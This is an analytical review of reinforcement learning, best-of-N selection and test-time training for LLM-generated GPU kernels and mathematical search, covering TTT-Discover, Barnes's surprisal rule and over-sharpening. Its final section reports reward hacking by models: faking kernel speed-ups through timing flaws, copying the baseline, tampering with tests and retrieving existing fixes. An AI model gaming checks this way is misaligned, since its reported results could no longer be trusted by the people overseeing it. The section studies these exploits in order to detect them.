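Training a model for the best of several attempts can also make its single attempts worse. Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma 2 9B to solve mathematics problems. With ordinary training, its success rate was 42.6% with 16 attempts and 22.2% with one. Training for the best of eight attempts raised the first rate to 48.4% but lowered the second to 20.7%.

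The choice of baseline also affects results. In one version of Walder and Karkhanis's method, no output ever gets a negative advantage, which makes the updates noisy, though they are correct on average. Takashiro and colleagues subtracted a further baseline so that the advantages in each group add up to zero. On mathematics problems, this raised pass@256 by 5.2% for one model and 2.4% for another. Bagirov and colleagues also found that subtracting the group mean gave a higher max@128 than the never-negative version on all five of their benchmarks.

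### Why the winner looks too good

When scores contain random errors, the highest score is probably an overestimate. Suppose 16 kernels all run as fast as the baseline, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1.6%, the earlier estimate for a median of five runs. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the winner will appear about 1.77 × 1.6% = 2.8% faster than the baseline. A pass-or-fail score has the same problem, since about eight of these kernels would pass a threshold at a speed-up of 1 by chance.

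The error matters less when the kernels really differ. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of s and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of e, both normally distributed. According to a formula from Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, the winner's score is then too high by an average of

κ × e² ÷ √(s² + e²)

where κ is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. If the kernels' true speeds vary by 10%, the 1.6% timing error inflates the winner's score by only about 0.4%. The overstatement is therefore largest when the candidates are nearly equal. Picking the wrong kernel then does little harm, but the reported improvement may not exist.

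Small test sets overstate the accuracy of the selected version much more. Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds. In each round, the model proposed four versions, and the software kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on questions not used for selection. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

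Scoring the finalists again can change which one wins. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes a search for bonus rewards that help reinforcement learning agents, with each candidate scored on three random seeds per task. The best candidate from evolutionary search scored 0.707, and the best from random search scored 0.610. On ten new seeds, all three evolutionary finalists scored lower and all three random-search finalists scored higher, which put random search ahead, 0.632 to 0.596. Lucky initial scores can explain why the evolutionary finalists fell, but not why the random-search finalists rose, so the new seeds may also have suited the two groups differently.

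For timed programs, the risk depends on how steady the measurements are. *KernelShift* (2026) reports that remeasuring selected kernels on new machines typically changed their speed-ups by only 1% and changed the ranking only among ties. But in one test in *KernelBrain* (2026), the slowest 1% of runs took at least 25% longer than the median run. *KREX* (2026) found substantial variation between runs for kernels that take less than a millisecond, even when nothing else was using the GPU.

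A sensible procedure is to time every candidate briefly, then time the best few again with many more runs and choose among them using only the new measurements. That choice also favours lucky results, so an unbiased estimate of the winner's speed needs one more measurement. *OptiML* (2026) describes a further precaution, discarding any candidate whose improvement is below a minimum size. Like the 5% margin in Dai and colleagues' milestones, this ignores differences too small to time reliably.

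Measuring again on new questions removes the bias but not the noise. When Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 new questions, the measured improvement was right on average, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

### Selection when scoring is expensive

Best-of-N requires a score for every sample, and compiling one GPU kernel can take tens of seconds. In *GPU Forecasters*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite a search that used 25,600 GPU evaluations to optimize a single kernel. They asked whether a language model could predict from the code which kernels were worth timing.

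The model takes the reference program, the new kernel and the GPU type as input, and assigns a probability to each of eight speed-up ranges, such as much slower or moderately faster. The kernel's predicted score is the average speed-up under those probabilities. The developer then times only the kernels with the highest predicted scores.

Khan and colleagues tested this on 480 working kernels for six tasks. When gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of Barnes's model, ranked the kernels, the fastest in the top 5% had 77% of the best available speed-up, and the fastest in the top half had 94%. These percentages are hard to judge without knowing how the speed-ups were distributed. If they were spread evenly from zero to the best, timing four kernels chosen at random would find one with 80% of the best speed-up on average.

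A better test is to use the predictions in a complete search. Khan and colleagues ran a search that generated four times as many kernels as usual but timed only the quarter with the highest predictions, so the number of GPU measurements stayed the same. Compared with timing every kernel generated, this found a faster kernel on three tasks, tied on one, and did worse on two, by about 5% and 7%. On those two tasks, the search had found kernels close to its final best within the first few steps, so extra candidates could improve the result only slightly.

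They also used reinforcement learning to improve the predictions. A binary reward for naming the right range reduced the recovered share of the best speed-up by 1.3 points, while adding a Brier score for the full set of probabilities raised it by 2.1 points. A graded reward makes sense here because the ranking uses all eight probabilities. But the untrained model's results varied by 3.9 points between repeats, so both changes could be noise.

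### Barnes's surprisal rule

Surprisal, the negative log-probability of an output, takes almost no extra computation because the model already computes the probabilities as it generates the output. Barnes argues that these probabilities reflect how common a piece of code is, not how fast it runs. Expert optimizations are rare in training data, so the fastest correct kernels may be the ones with the highest surprisal.

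To test this, Barnes took the 64 kernels for each of the five tasks in the second section, sampled another 64 per task with a second random seed, and discarded the incorrect ones. The table compares ways of choosing among the rest. A choice counts as a success if the chosen kernel was faster than the baseline.

| Choice among correct kernels | Success | Mean speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest, after timing all of them | 100% | 226.9 |
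| Fastest of the three most surprising | 100% | 139.0 |
| Most surprising | 80% | 41.2 |
| Random | 59.2% | 30.0 |
| Most confident (least surprising) | 50% | 11.6 |

The 30-point gap between the most surprising and the most confident kernel comes from only ten choices, one for each combination of task and seed. The surprising kernel succeeded in eight and the confident one in five. The two rules had different outcomes in three cases, all of which favoured surprisal. If neither rule were better, all three would favour surprisal one time in eight, which gives Barnes's one-sided p-value of 0.125. A two-sided test would give 0.25.

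A test that uses the sizes of the speed-ups gives a p-value of 0.084. Both tests treat the ten choices as independent, although they come from only five tasks. The comparison with random choice is weaker still, because ten random choices would produce eight or more successes about 15% of the time if each had the same 59.2% chance of success.

Timing the three most surprising kernels matched the full search only on the pass-or-fail measure, and the mean speed-up was 39% lower. Barnes does not compare this method with timing three random kernels. In Barnes's figures, at least one kernel was faster than the baseline in 72.4% of random pairs and 89.5% of random groups of four, even with wrong kernels included. Three random kernels would therefore have done almost as well on the pass-or-fail measure.

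The wider data give little support to the idea that surprising kernels are faster. Across 550 correct kernels, the rank correlation between log-probability and speed-up was −0.047. The negative sign is consistent with Barnes's view, but the correlation is too small to distinguish from zero, and it disappeared after controlling for code length. The second section's correlation of −0.20 between surprisal and speed-up points the other way, though that sample probably included wrong kernels, which score zero.

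Barnes replies that the rule depends only on the single most surprising kernel for each task, which an overall correlation could miss. This is possible, but splitting the kernels into quarters by surprisal doesn't show an advantage at the extreme either. In the most surprising quarter, 47.4% of kernels were faster than the baseline, compared with 81.0%, 72.3% and 43.9% in the second, third and least surprising quarters. These figures mix the tasks together, and 79% of the most surprising quarter came from one task, so they can't show whether Barnes is right. A correlation calculated separately for each task would be more informative.

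Barnes also compared the two rules on 19 of the 20 test tasks, leaving out one for which the model never wrote a correct kernel. Surprisal did better on nine of the 19. It did better on six of the eight tasks where the kernels' log-probabilities varied widely, and on three of the other 11, where the model wrote nearly identical kernels. Barnes concludes that surprisal works only when the solutions vary, which is plausible because it can't usefully rank near-copies. But six or more wins out of eight would happen by chance 14% of the time, and the eight tasks include some on which Barnes first found the effect.

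Even if the rule works, it saves little time, because the developer must still compile and run all 64 kernels to discard the wrong ones. Surprisal only replaces the timing. A few quick runs of each correct kernel would take some extra time but would probably predict its speed much better. Surprisal would save more if developers could use it before the correctness check, but Barnes leaves that to future work. The rule could easily fail there, because the most surprising outputs are often nonsense.

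### Where confidence works better

No one seems to have independently replicated Barnes's result, and methods for other tasks usually select confident outputs. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) proposes choosing the answer for which the model's next-token probabilities are, on average, furthest from uniform. This measure separated correct answers from incorrect ones better than the alternatives tested, and it worked best with many samples. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) describes a related method that discards low-confidence reasoning and takes a majority vote among the remaining answers.

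These results don't contradict Barnes's, because they come from methods that use confidence to guess which answers are correct when no evaluator is available, while Barnes's rule applies only after an evaluator has removed the wrong kernels. A common approach could be more likely to work than a rare one and still be slower when both work. With a binary evaluator, neither rule would matter at that stage, since all the remaining outputs would have the same score.

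A model's confidence is also an unreliable guide to correctness. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports accuracy when developers keep only the programs a model is most confident about. CodeLlama's accuracy rose from 46.0% for all programs to 65.8% for the most confident tenth. OpenCoder, a stronger model, had an accuracy of about 71% for both groups, but 67.4% for the most confident quarter. On another benchmark, none of the programs in CodeLlama's most confident quarter passed.

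## With a dense score, should compute go to more samples or to more training?

With a budget of a few hundred samples, there is little evidence that updating a model's weights beats sampling. With tens of thousands of samples, a dense score is most useful for choosing earlier solutions to build on. Training can then improve results further, but mainly if its objective favours the highest scores over the average. On most problems in the latest comparisons, searches that leave the weights unchanged do at least as well as training.

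Two studies from early 2026 used the same model, gpt-oss-120b, but seemed to reach opposite conclusions. Barnes found that sampling beat test-time training, while Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, found the reverse on every problem where they compared the two.

### Sampling against a few training steps

Barnes sampled 64 kernels for each of 20 KernelBench tasks and found at least one kernel that was correct and faster than the baseline for 18 of the tasks. On the five tasks used for test-time training, the best checkpoint from one to five training steps had an average fast_1 of 30.6% over three seeds. A single sample from the untrained model succeeded 53.3% of the time on those tasks, so Barnes concluded that training was worse than drawing one sample.

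The 18 out of 20 is the share of tasks with at least one success in 64 attempts, while the 30.6% is the share of individual kernels that succeed. In the run tabulated in the second section, every task had at least one success among its 32 kernels at every step, so best-of-32 would have solved all five tasks before and after training, as best-of-64 did.

The 53.3% and the 30.6% are the same kind of figure, but training cannot explain the gap between them. Barnes keeps the checkpoint with the highest fast_1, and the untrained model is one of the candidates, so the selected score cannot be lower than the untrained model's score in the same run. If the selected checkpoints averaged 30.6%, the untrained model averaged at most 30.6% in those three runs, although it scored 53.3% when Barnes tested sampling. In the one run with full results, it scored 37.5%, more than four standard errors below 53.3%.

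A second set of five tasks has the same problem. The untrained model's fast_1 was 36.9% in the sampling test but 17.5% at the start of the training run, and it was 16.3% after one training step. Barnes reports a 20.6-point deficit for training, but 19.4 of those points were there before training began. The paper gives the same weights, prompt and sampling settings for both tests, so an unreported difference, perhaps in hardware or timing, probably caused the gap.

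The budgets also differed slightly. Best-of-64 on five tasks takes 320 kernels, but the training run had used 480 by step 2, its best checkpoint. Sampling 320 kernels took 42 minutes, while a training step with the same number took about an hour. For a developer who wants one fast kernel, the most useful comparison would be the best speed-up each method finds in the same time, but Barnes reports the best speed-ups only for sampling.

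### How TTT-Discover works

Yuksekgonul and colleagues published their method, TTT-Discover, in January 2026. It trains a model on a single problem to find one excellent solution, and the model's average performance doesn't matter. Each run has 50 steps:

1. Choose eight earlier solutions from a buffer as starting points.
2. Sample 64 rollouts from each, 512 in total. In each rollout, the model reasons about the problem and writes code.
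3. Run the code, score the results and add them to the buffer.
4. Update a LoRA adapter once, using all 512 scores.

After 25,600 rollouts, the method returns the solution with the highest score. A run costs about $500.

The training objective for each starting point is

J = log E[e^(βR)]

where R is the reward and β controls how strongly the objective favours high scores. Leaving out a penalty for drifting from the original model, the advantage of rollout i is

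Aᵢ = e^(βrᵢ) ÷ (average of e^(βr) over the group) − 1

The table shows the results of this formula for the four kernels from the previous section. Two of the kernels are wrong, and the other two have speed-ups of 1.1 and 3.0.

| β | Each wrong kernel | Speed-up 1.1 | Speed-up 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.10 | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| 1 | −0.84 | −0.52 | +2.20 |
| 3 | −1.00 | −0.99 | +2.99 |

With a small β, the update is close to ordinary training on the average score, while a large β encourages only the best kernel and treats the slower correct one almost like a wrong one. No fixed β worked well on every task. Too large a value made early training unstable, and too small a value made the advantages vanish later, as improvements shrank. TTT-Discover therefore sets β separately for each starting point by limiting how far the reweighted outputs may move from the model's current distribution.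 This keeps small improvements useful late in a run, but it can magnify timing noise, as GRPO's division by the standard deviation does.

To choose starting points, the method gives each stored solution s a priority:

priority(s) = Q(s) + c × P(s) × √(1 + T) ÷ (1 + n(s))

Q(s) is the best score reached so far from s, or the score of s itself if the search hasn't expanded it yet. P(s) is larger for solutions that rank higher in the buffer, n(s) counts how often the search has expanded s or its descendants, T is the total number of expansions, and c sets the weight of the second term. The first term favours solutions that have already led to good results, and the second favours promising ones that the search has rarely expanded.

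Reuse can help a lot when a good solution needs several improvements. Suppose it needs three, and each sample has an independent 1% chance of making each one. About one sample in a million would make all three. If the search can recognize and keep each improvement, it needs about 100 samples for each, or 300 in total. A pass-or-fail score for the finished solution would not distinguish samples with one or two of the improvements from samples with none. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that their method currently works only with continuous rewards.

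### What TTT-Discover gained over sampling

The baseline, best-of-25,600, drew the same number of samples from the same model without training or reuse. In the first three problems below, a program constructs a mathematical function that proves a bound on an unknown constant. Erdős's minimum overlap problem, for example, is to find how evenly one can spread the differences between two equal halves of the numbers from 1 to 2n. TriMul is a GPU kernel from a competition, timed in microseconds. The next two are programming contests, and the last is a method for removing noise from gene measurements in single cells.

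| Problem | Better | Best human | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul on an Nvidia H100 | Lower | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Geometry contest | Higher | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
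| Scheduling contest, millions | Higher | 847.7 | 772.4 | 848.4 |
| Gene measurements (blood cells) | Higher | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The gain over sampling is largest on TriMul, where TTT-Discover's kernel ran 4.6 times as fast as the best of 25,600 independent samples. On Erdős's problem, sampling alone beat the human record by about 40% as much as TTT-Discover did. TTT-Discover improved on the sampling result by only 0.00003, or 0.008%, though even tiny improvements to such a bound are mathematical results. On the geometry contest, the gain over sampling was 2.3%, and both methods probably benefited from starting with a program that would have come fifth in the original contest.

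These comparisons test training and reuse together. Yuksekgonul and colleagues separated them on TriMul, using the same number of rollouts each time:

| Training | Reuses earlier solutions | Best time, microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 5,352 |
| Average reward | No | 5,329 |
| Favours the highest scores | No | 5,274 |
| None | Yes | 2,061 |
| Average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| Favours the highest scores, fixed β | Yes | 1,484 |
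| Favours the highest scores, adaptive β | Yes | 1,203 |

Reuse without training made the best kernel 2.6 times as fast. Adding the full training objective increased its speed by a further factor of 1.7, but the same objective gained only 1.5% without reuse. Ordinary training on the average reward added almost nothing, with or without reuse.

Barnes used ordinary GRPO without reuse, which is closest to the second row. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that this kind of training barely improved on sampling, even with 80 times as many rollouts. The two studies agree about ordinary training, and TTT-Discover's success depends on parts that Barnes did not test. Each row comes from a single run, but the difference between the rows with and without reuse is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

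### Do denser rewards need fewer training steps?

Barnes offers a different explanation, the Reward Compression Principle, in which the number of useful training steps falls as the reward becomes denser. A dense reward supposedly teaches the model everything it can within one or two steps, and further training only narrows the model's output. Sparse rewards would need many more steps. According to Barnes, TTT-Discover benefits from 50 steps because its rewards are sparse, and it has no sampling baseline with a matched budget.

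TTT-Discover uses continuous rewards and compares against a best-of-25,600 baseline with the same sampling budget, so both descriptions of it are wrong. On TriMul, correct kernels get higher rewards for running faster and incorrect ones get zero, which is the same kind of reward as Barnes's. New records are rare on such problems, but TTT-Discover also rewards solutions that fall short of a record.

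The two studies differ in so many other ways that density isn't needed to explain their results:

| Setting | Barnes | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|
| Problems trained together | 5 | 1 |
| Total rollouts | 320 in the matched comparison | 25,600 |
| Rollouts per step | 160 | 512 |
| Length of each output | At most 1,024 tokens | About 16,000 tokens |
| Objective | Average speed-up | Highest scores |
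| Starting point | The original task | Earlier solutions |
| Measure of success | Share of kernels faster than the baseline | The single best solution |

The difference in scale is even larger when measured in tokens. Barnes's 320 rollouts contained about 313,000 tokens, and a TTT-Discover run generates about 1,300 times as many.

The learning-rate tests in Barnes's own paper also fit the hypothesis poorly. If training stopped helping once the model had absorbed the reward, a lower learning rate should delay that point. Instead, fast_1 peaked earlier at lower rates: at step 2 with a learning rate of 0.00001, at step 1 with 0.000001, and before any training with 0.0000003. The untrained model's score varied enough between runs that noise could easily produce this pattern.

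TTT-Discover's results also favor training. When the search reused solutions without training, both the average and the best TriMul score stagnated, but with the full method they kept improving. Fifty training steps on a dense reward were therefore useful with a suitable objective and starting points.

The weaker hypothesis that a graded reward can speed up early learning is more plausible. Partial credit for unit tests did so in Li and colleagues' GRPO runs, but a faster start doesn't mean training should stop after one or two steps.

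### Over-sharpening

The mechanism behind Barnes's worry is real. Suppose a model writes a mediocre but correct kernel 30% of the time and an excellent one 1% of the time. A group of 32 samples then contains no excellent kernel 72% of the time. Updates from those groups can make the excellent kernel less likely, as with the rare solutions in the third section. If its probability falls to 0.1%, the chance of finding it in 64 samples drops from 47% to 6%, even if the average score rises.

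For example, in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to speed up C++ programs, with the speed-up as the reward for a correct program. They measured speed in a simulator, so there was no timing noise. The model could reliably earn a reward of 1 by copying its input. At first, 74.4% of its programs were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster.

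With GRPO and RLOO, the model soon learned to copy. More than 98% of its programs became correct, but the faster programs, which had been 2.1% of the total, disappeared. The best of 1,024 samples had an average speed-up of only 0.98 with GRPO and 0.96 with RLOO.

The researchers' alternative, TailRL, raises the log-probability of exceeding each possible score. With N rewards sorted from lowest to highest, and r₀ = 0, each rollout's credit is

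creditᵢ = creditᵢ₋₁ + (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁) ÷ (N − i + 1)

starting from zero. At each score level, the rollouts that exceed it share one unit of credit equally, so a score that only one rollout reaches earns it the full unit. For the four kernels above, the credits are 0, 0, 0.55 and 2.45. The fastest kernel gets 4.5 times as much credit as the slower correct one, although its speed-up is only 2.7 times as large.

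With TailRL, the best of 1,024 samples averaged a speed-up of 7.7, and the mean reward rose to 2.92, almost three times the reward for copying. GRPO and RLOO also raised the mean reward, because most programs scored zero at first, but it levelled off just below 1 once the model was copying. Ramasubramanian and colleagues repeated each method with three seeds. They trained on many programs in advance, so their results concern ordinary training, but the results show that a dense reward can lead to severe over-sharpening and that a different objective can prevent it.

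In Barnes's probe of over-sharpening, described in the second section, the rank correlation between speed-up and surprisal, or negative log-likelihood (NLL), moved from −0.198 before training to −0.275 after eight steps. As printed, these values mean that faster kernels became relatively more likely. Training on speed-ups should have that effect, but Barnes concluded the opposite.

The paper lists average NLLs of 6.66 to 6.86. Average log-probabilities would be negative, which suggests that the calculation used their negatives. Barnes's reading would be right if the calculation had used the log-probabilities themselves.

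A second correlation has a similar problem. Among the quarter of kernels that Barnes considers most important for selection, it reportedly went from −0.237 to −0.442 by step 3. With the sign as printed, this also means that faster kernels became relatively more likely. The p-value of about 10⁻¹⁶ fits a correlation over all 320 kernels, but 80 kernels would give roughly 0.00004, so it is unclear which kernels the correlation describes.

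A better test would examine each task separately, exclude wrong kernels, and check whether the fastest correct ones became less likely. It would also measure the best score among many new samples after each step. If over-sharpening occurred, that best score would fall while the average stayed stable or rose.

Some of Barnes's other results suggest that training narrowed the model's abilities. After the model trained on the first five tasks, its fast_1 on the second five fell from 17.5% to 7.5%. After it trained on the second five, its score on the first five fell from 37.5% to 31.25%, a smaller change that could be noise. Poor transfer would matter for a model intended for general use, but much less for a method like TTT-Discover, which trains a separate adapter for each problem.

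### Testing the effect of a threshold

Barnes proposes testing the density hypothesis by converting the speed-up into a pass-or-fail reward and seeing whether the best checkpoint comes later. Everything except the reward would stay the same, including the model, tasks, samples per step and learning rate. With enough seeds, this could separate the effect of density from the many other differences between the two studies.

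The result would depend on the threshold as well as the number of reward values. On Task 12, every sampled kernel was already faster than the baseline. A threshold at a speed-up of 1 would give all of them the same reward, so no GRPO steps on that task would be useful. The graded reward could still favour faster kernels, in which case density would increase the number of useful steps, the reverse of what Barnes predicts. A threshold at a speed-up of 10 could have the opposite effect.

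No one seems to have published this exact test. Dai and colleagues found that milestones worked better than the plain speed-up, but they used ordinary training and didn't compare when each run peaked. Ramasubramanian and colleagues found that a model trained on a single threshold can do well at that threshold but remain poor at higher scores. Their finding supports keeping the graded score if developers want the best possible result, but it doesn't show how many training steps each reward needs.

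The closest comparison during test-time training comes from Juneja, Jain and colleagues' *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B to propose machine learning experiments, which another model carried out. They tried four rewards on three tasks and scaled the scores so that 0 is the baseline and 1 is the best human result.

| Reward | Average result |
|---|---|
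| 1 for beating the baseline, otherwise 0 | 0.210 |
| 1 for beating the best result so far, otherwise 0 | 0.290 |
| Four values, with the highest for scores of at least 0.80 | 0.294 |
| Four values, with the highest for the top 30% of scores so far | 1.033 |

The last two rewards have the same number of values, so where the threshold was set apparently mattered far more than the number of values. A threshold that rises with the model's scores keeps the top reward achievable without letting every attempt earn it.

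But the 1.033 may be too high. The three scores it is based on almost exactly match those the paper reports elsewhere for OpenAI's o3 without test-time training. Another table gives the trained Qwen3-4B an average of about 0.76 on the same tasks, which would still be well above the averages for the other rewards. Juneja and colleagues did not include the raw score as a reward, so their comparison cannot test Barnes's hypothesis.

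### Search without changing the weights

Evolutionary search also builds on earlier solutions, but it doesn't change the model's weights. The software stores programs with their scores, puts some of the better ones into a prompt, and asks the model to improve or combine them. It then scores the new programs and adds them to the store. Google's AlphaEvolve, the best-known system of this kind, set several of the mathematical records that TTT-Discover tried to beat. These systems rely on graded scores to decide which imperfect programs to develop further.

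Yuksekgonul and colleagues also ran OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, with the same model and 25,600 rollouts. It did better than independent sampling on both autocorrelation problems but worse on the Erdős problem. OpenEvolve was at a disadvantage because its prompts grew so long that the model often ran out of room before finishing an answer.

Later in 2026, other frozen-weight searches matched TTT-Discover. One was SimpleTES, which *CURIO* (2026) describes as running several searches in parallel, each refining its own solutions and reusing its history. Another, from *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), kept TTT-Discover's search but replaced its weight updates with a written memory. Every few steps, the model summarizes what caused programs to fail and which ideas raised scores. It then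 adapts those ideas to the next programs it tries to improve.

The table compares these methods on the three mathematical problems. All of them used gpt-oss-120b.

| Method | Erdős (lower is better) | First inequality (lower) | Second inequality (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 0.380965 | 1.50719 | 0.9449 |
| TTT-Discover's search, no training | 0.380945 | 1.50597 | 0.9537 |
| TTT-Discover | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |
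| SimpleTES | 0.380868 | 1.50387 | 0.9627 |
| TTT-Discover's search with memory | 0.380862 | 1.50275 | 0.9608 |

Training clearly improves TTT-Discover's basic search here, but a better search with frozen weights can do as well. Reusing earlier solutions doesn't always help either, since a search that keeps returning to its early successes may miss a better approach. On Erdős's problem, 25,600 independent samples reached 0.380906, better than both OpenEvolve and TTT-Discover's search without training.

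The SimpleTES figures come from a table in *HarnessTTT* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026). SimpleTES beat TTT-Discover on six of the seven problems with results for both in the table. On TriMul, where Ma and colleagues retimed both kernels on the same GPU, SimpleTES's took 1,183 microseconds and TTT-Discover's took 1,291. Most of the other margins were below 1%. The table collects each system's reported results, so the budgets may differ.

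Liu and colleagues held more of the search constant. They made nine comparisons across five tasks, three models and two search methods. Training beat the basic frozen-weight search in seven of them, and memory beat training in all nine. With Qwen3-8B, memory also used 83% to 85% less computation than training and took about half the time, not counting the evaluation of solutions.

But they took the training scores from earlier papers instead of repeating those runs, and many of the differences are small enough for luck to matter. For example, on the second autocorrelation inequality, Qwen3-8B scored 0.9448 with neither training nor memory, 0.9472 with training alone, 0.9492 with memory alone, and 0.9441 with both. Training and memory may interfere with each other, but variation between runs could also explain the low combined score. *CURIO* treats search and training as complementary, and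 TTT-Discover's results on TriMul support that view.

Ma and colleagues compared training and search at a much smaller budget, close to Barnes's. They tried three ways of learning from 320 rollouts on two mathematical problems. The first updated the weights of the model that solves the problem, as in TTT-Discover. The second left all weights unchanged and revised that model's harness (its instructions, tools and search settings). The third trained a separate model to write better harnesses.

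After 128 rollouts, training the harness writer reached a rescaled score (higher is better) of 1.00 on Erdős's problem and 0.90 on the second autocorrelation inequality. Revising the harness without training reached 0.34 and 0.41. Training the solver came last on both, with a score too low to appear on the graph for Erdős's problem and 0.26 on the inequality. These are single runs, but they suggest that a few hundred rollouts are too few to improve a solver's weights much. They also show that training can help at that scale if it improves the search procedure.

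That training depended on how Ma and colleagues handled the dense score. They measured each improvement as a fraction of the remaining gap to a strong reference solution, treated differences below 0.001 as ties, and did not divide by the group's standard deviation. They also gave extra credit to the best result in each group. In a longer test on circle packing, standard GRPO reached 0.38 and an untrained harness writer reached 0.14, on a scale where this method's final score was 1.00.

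Even without training, developers must divide their samples between trying new approaches and refining old ones. *Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery* (2026) compares ways to split a fixed budget when searching for equations that fit data. The best results came from exploring a moderate number of candidates in parallel, and that number grew with the total budget.

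## Are dense rewards easier to cheat than binary ones?

Reward hacking means raising a score without doing what its designers wanted it to measure. A graded score with no upper limit can reward this more, because exploiting a flaw in the measurement may raise the score more than any real improvement would. But models also cheat on binary checks, especially on tasks they rarely solve honestly. This cheating can be harder to notice, because a false pass looks just like a real one, while an implausible speed-up on a graded score can alert the developer. No one seems to have published a controlled comparison of cheating rates under the two kinds of reward. The closest evidence is that isolating the evaluator from the model's code made a graded score far harder to cheat.

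### How much a flaw can pay

Li, Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for speed-ups during training and found that it had exploited a weakness in KernelBench's timing. The evaluator reported an 18-fold speed-up, but the program ran no faster than before.

Suppose an honest kernel earns its speed-up of 1.3 when it works, an exploit earns 18 when it works, and either earns zero when it fails. The table shows how often the exploit has to work to earn a higher average reward than honest attempts.

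| Honest attempts that work | Exploit's break-even rate, plain speed-up | Exploit's break-even rate, 1 for beating the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.2% | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6% | 50% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 5% |

Even an unreliable exploit is worth trying when the reward is the plain speed-up. Under the binary reward, an exploit must succeed more often than honest attempts to be worth trying, which is easy only on hard tasks, where honest attempts usually fail.

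GRPO's rescaling limits the effect of a huge score. Suppose one kernel in a group of 16 has a false speed-up of 18. If the other 15 succeed legitimately, the false one gets an advantage of +3.87 when the reward is the plain speed-up and 0 when the reward is binary. If the other 15 fail, it gets +3.87 under both rewards.

Baronio and colleagues found that their 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference program instead of writing a kernel. They think the copies were often the only attempts that earned a reward, so GRPO reinforced them strongly. They switched to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model, but it still sometimes rewrote only the simple operations and left the slow ones in PyTorch.

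Partial credit also lets a model settle for an easy intermediate reward. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues saw empty programs, and Baronio and colleagues' early runs produced kernels that compiled but didn't work. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a model to write programs that a proof checker can verify. Credit for programs that built successfully got the training started, but it also encouraged templates aimed at building. The paper calls the pass-or-fail check "similarly brittle", because a program can pass when its specification requires too little or a helper function gives away the answer.

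### False passes on binary checks

Many exploits don't need a graded score. Tehrani and colleagues list six types, including calling the baseline directly and defining a new kernel that the program never uses. All six return correct outputs without a useful new kernel, so a binary test of correctness would accept them. But without a separate check, the team's graded reward would give 0.55 out of 1 to a program that only matches the baseline's speed, while a binary reward for running at least 5% faster would give it nothing.

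Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) examines agents that fix bugs in real software and earn a pass-or-fail reward from its tests. The team had removed later versions of the code, which could reveal the fix, and cut off internet access where a task didn't need it. Agents still retrieved an existing solution in about 4% of attempts, and 72% of those passed, compared with 60% of all attempts. They tampered with the tests in another 4%, but only 47% of those passed, perhaps partly because agents resort to tampering on harder tasks.

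The team then filtered out poorly specified tasks and monitored the agents' behaviour during training. On three versions of SWE-bench, passes obtained by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while honest passes rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. If both figures are shares of all attempts, the total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so the pass rate alone would have made the better model look worse.

A graded score sometimes makes a false result easier to notice. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes an AI-written kernel with a reported speed-up of 104.89 on KernelBench. The kernel was reading garbage, but it passed the company's checks until the team added a test for deterministic output. With a binary score, the result would have looked like an ordinary pass, but a speed-up above 100 is a reason to inspect the code. A smaller false speed-up, such as 1.2, would be as easy to miss as a false pass.

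### Can speed-ups of 860 and 192 be real?

Barnes's two largest speed-ups, 859.8 and 191.7, also need a closer look. They come from KernelBench Level 1 Tasks 4 and 5, which AIKG's *KernelBench Level1 Kernel Generation Success Rate Report* lists as multiplying a matrix by a vector and multiplying a matrix by a single number.

Both tasks need little arithmetic for each matrix entry, so the speed of the GPU's memory limits how fast a kernel can run. A correct kernel must read every entry at least once, and in Task 5 it must also write an equally large result. Barnes checked selected kernels on an Nvidia H100, whose memory can move about 3.35 terabytes per second according to Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*.

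Take a matrix of one gigabyte. Reading it once takes an H100 at least

1 GB ÷ 3,350 GB per second = 0.30 milliseconds

For a genuine speed-up of 859.8, the baseline would have to take at least 0.26 seconds. Whatever the size of the matrix, the baseline would be using at most 1/859.8 of the memory's full speed, because the new kernel can't exceed that speed.

| Task | Speed-up | Most memory bandwidth the baseline could have used | On an H100 |
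|---|---|---|---|
| 4, matrix times vector | 859.8 | 0.12% | 3.9 GB per second |
| 5, matrix times number | 191.7 | 0.52% | 17.5 GB per second |

These shares are implausibly low for PyTorch. Multiplying a matrix by a number is one of the simplest GPU operations, and a standard routine should use most of the available bandwidth. Matrix-vector routines can be inefficient for unusual shapes, but a slowdown of several hundred times would be extraordinary.

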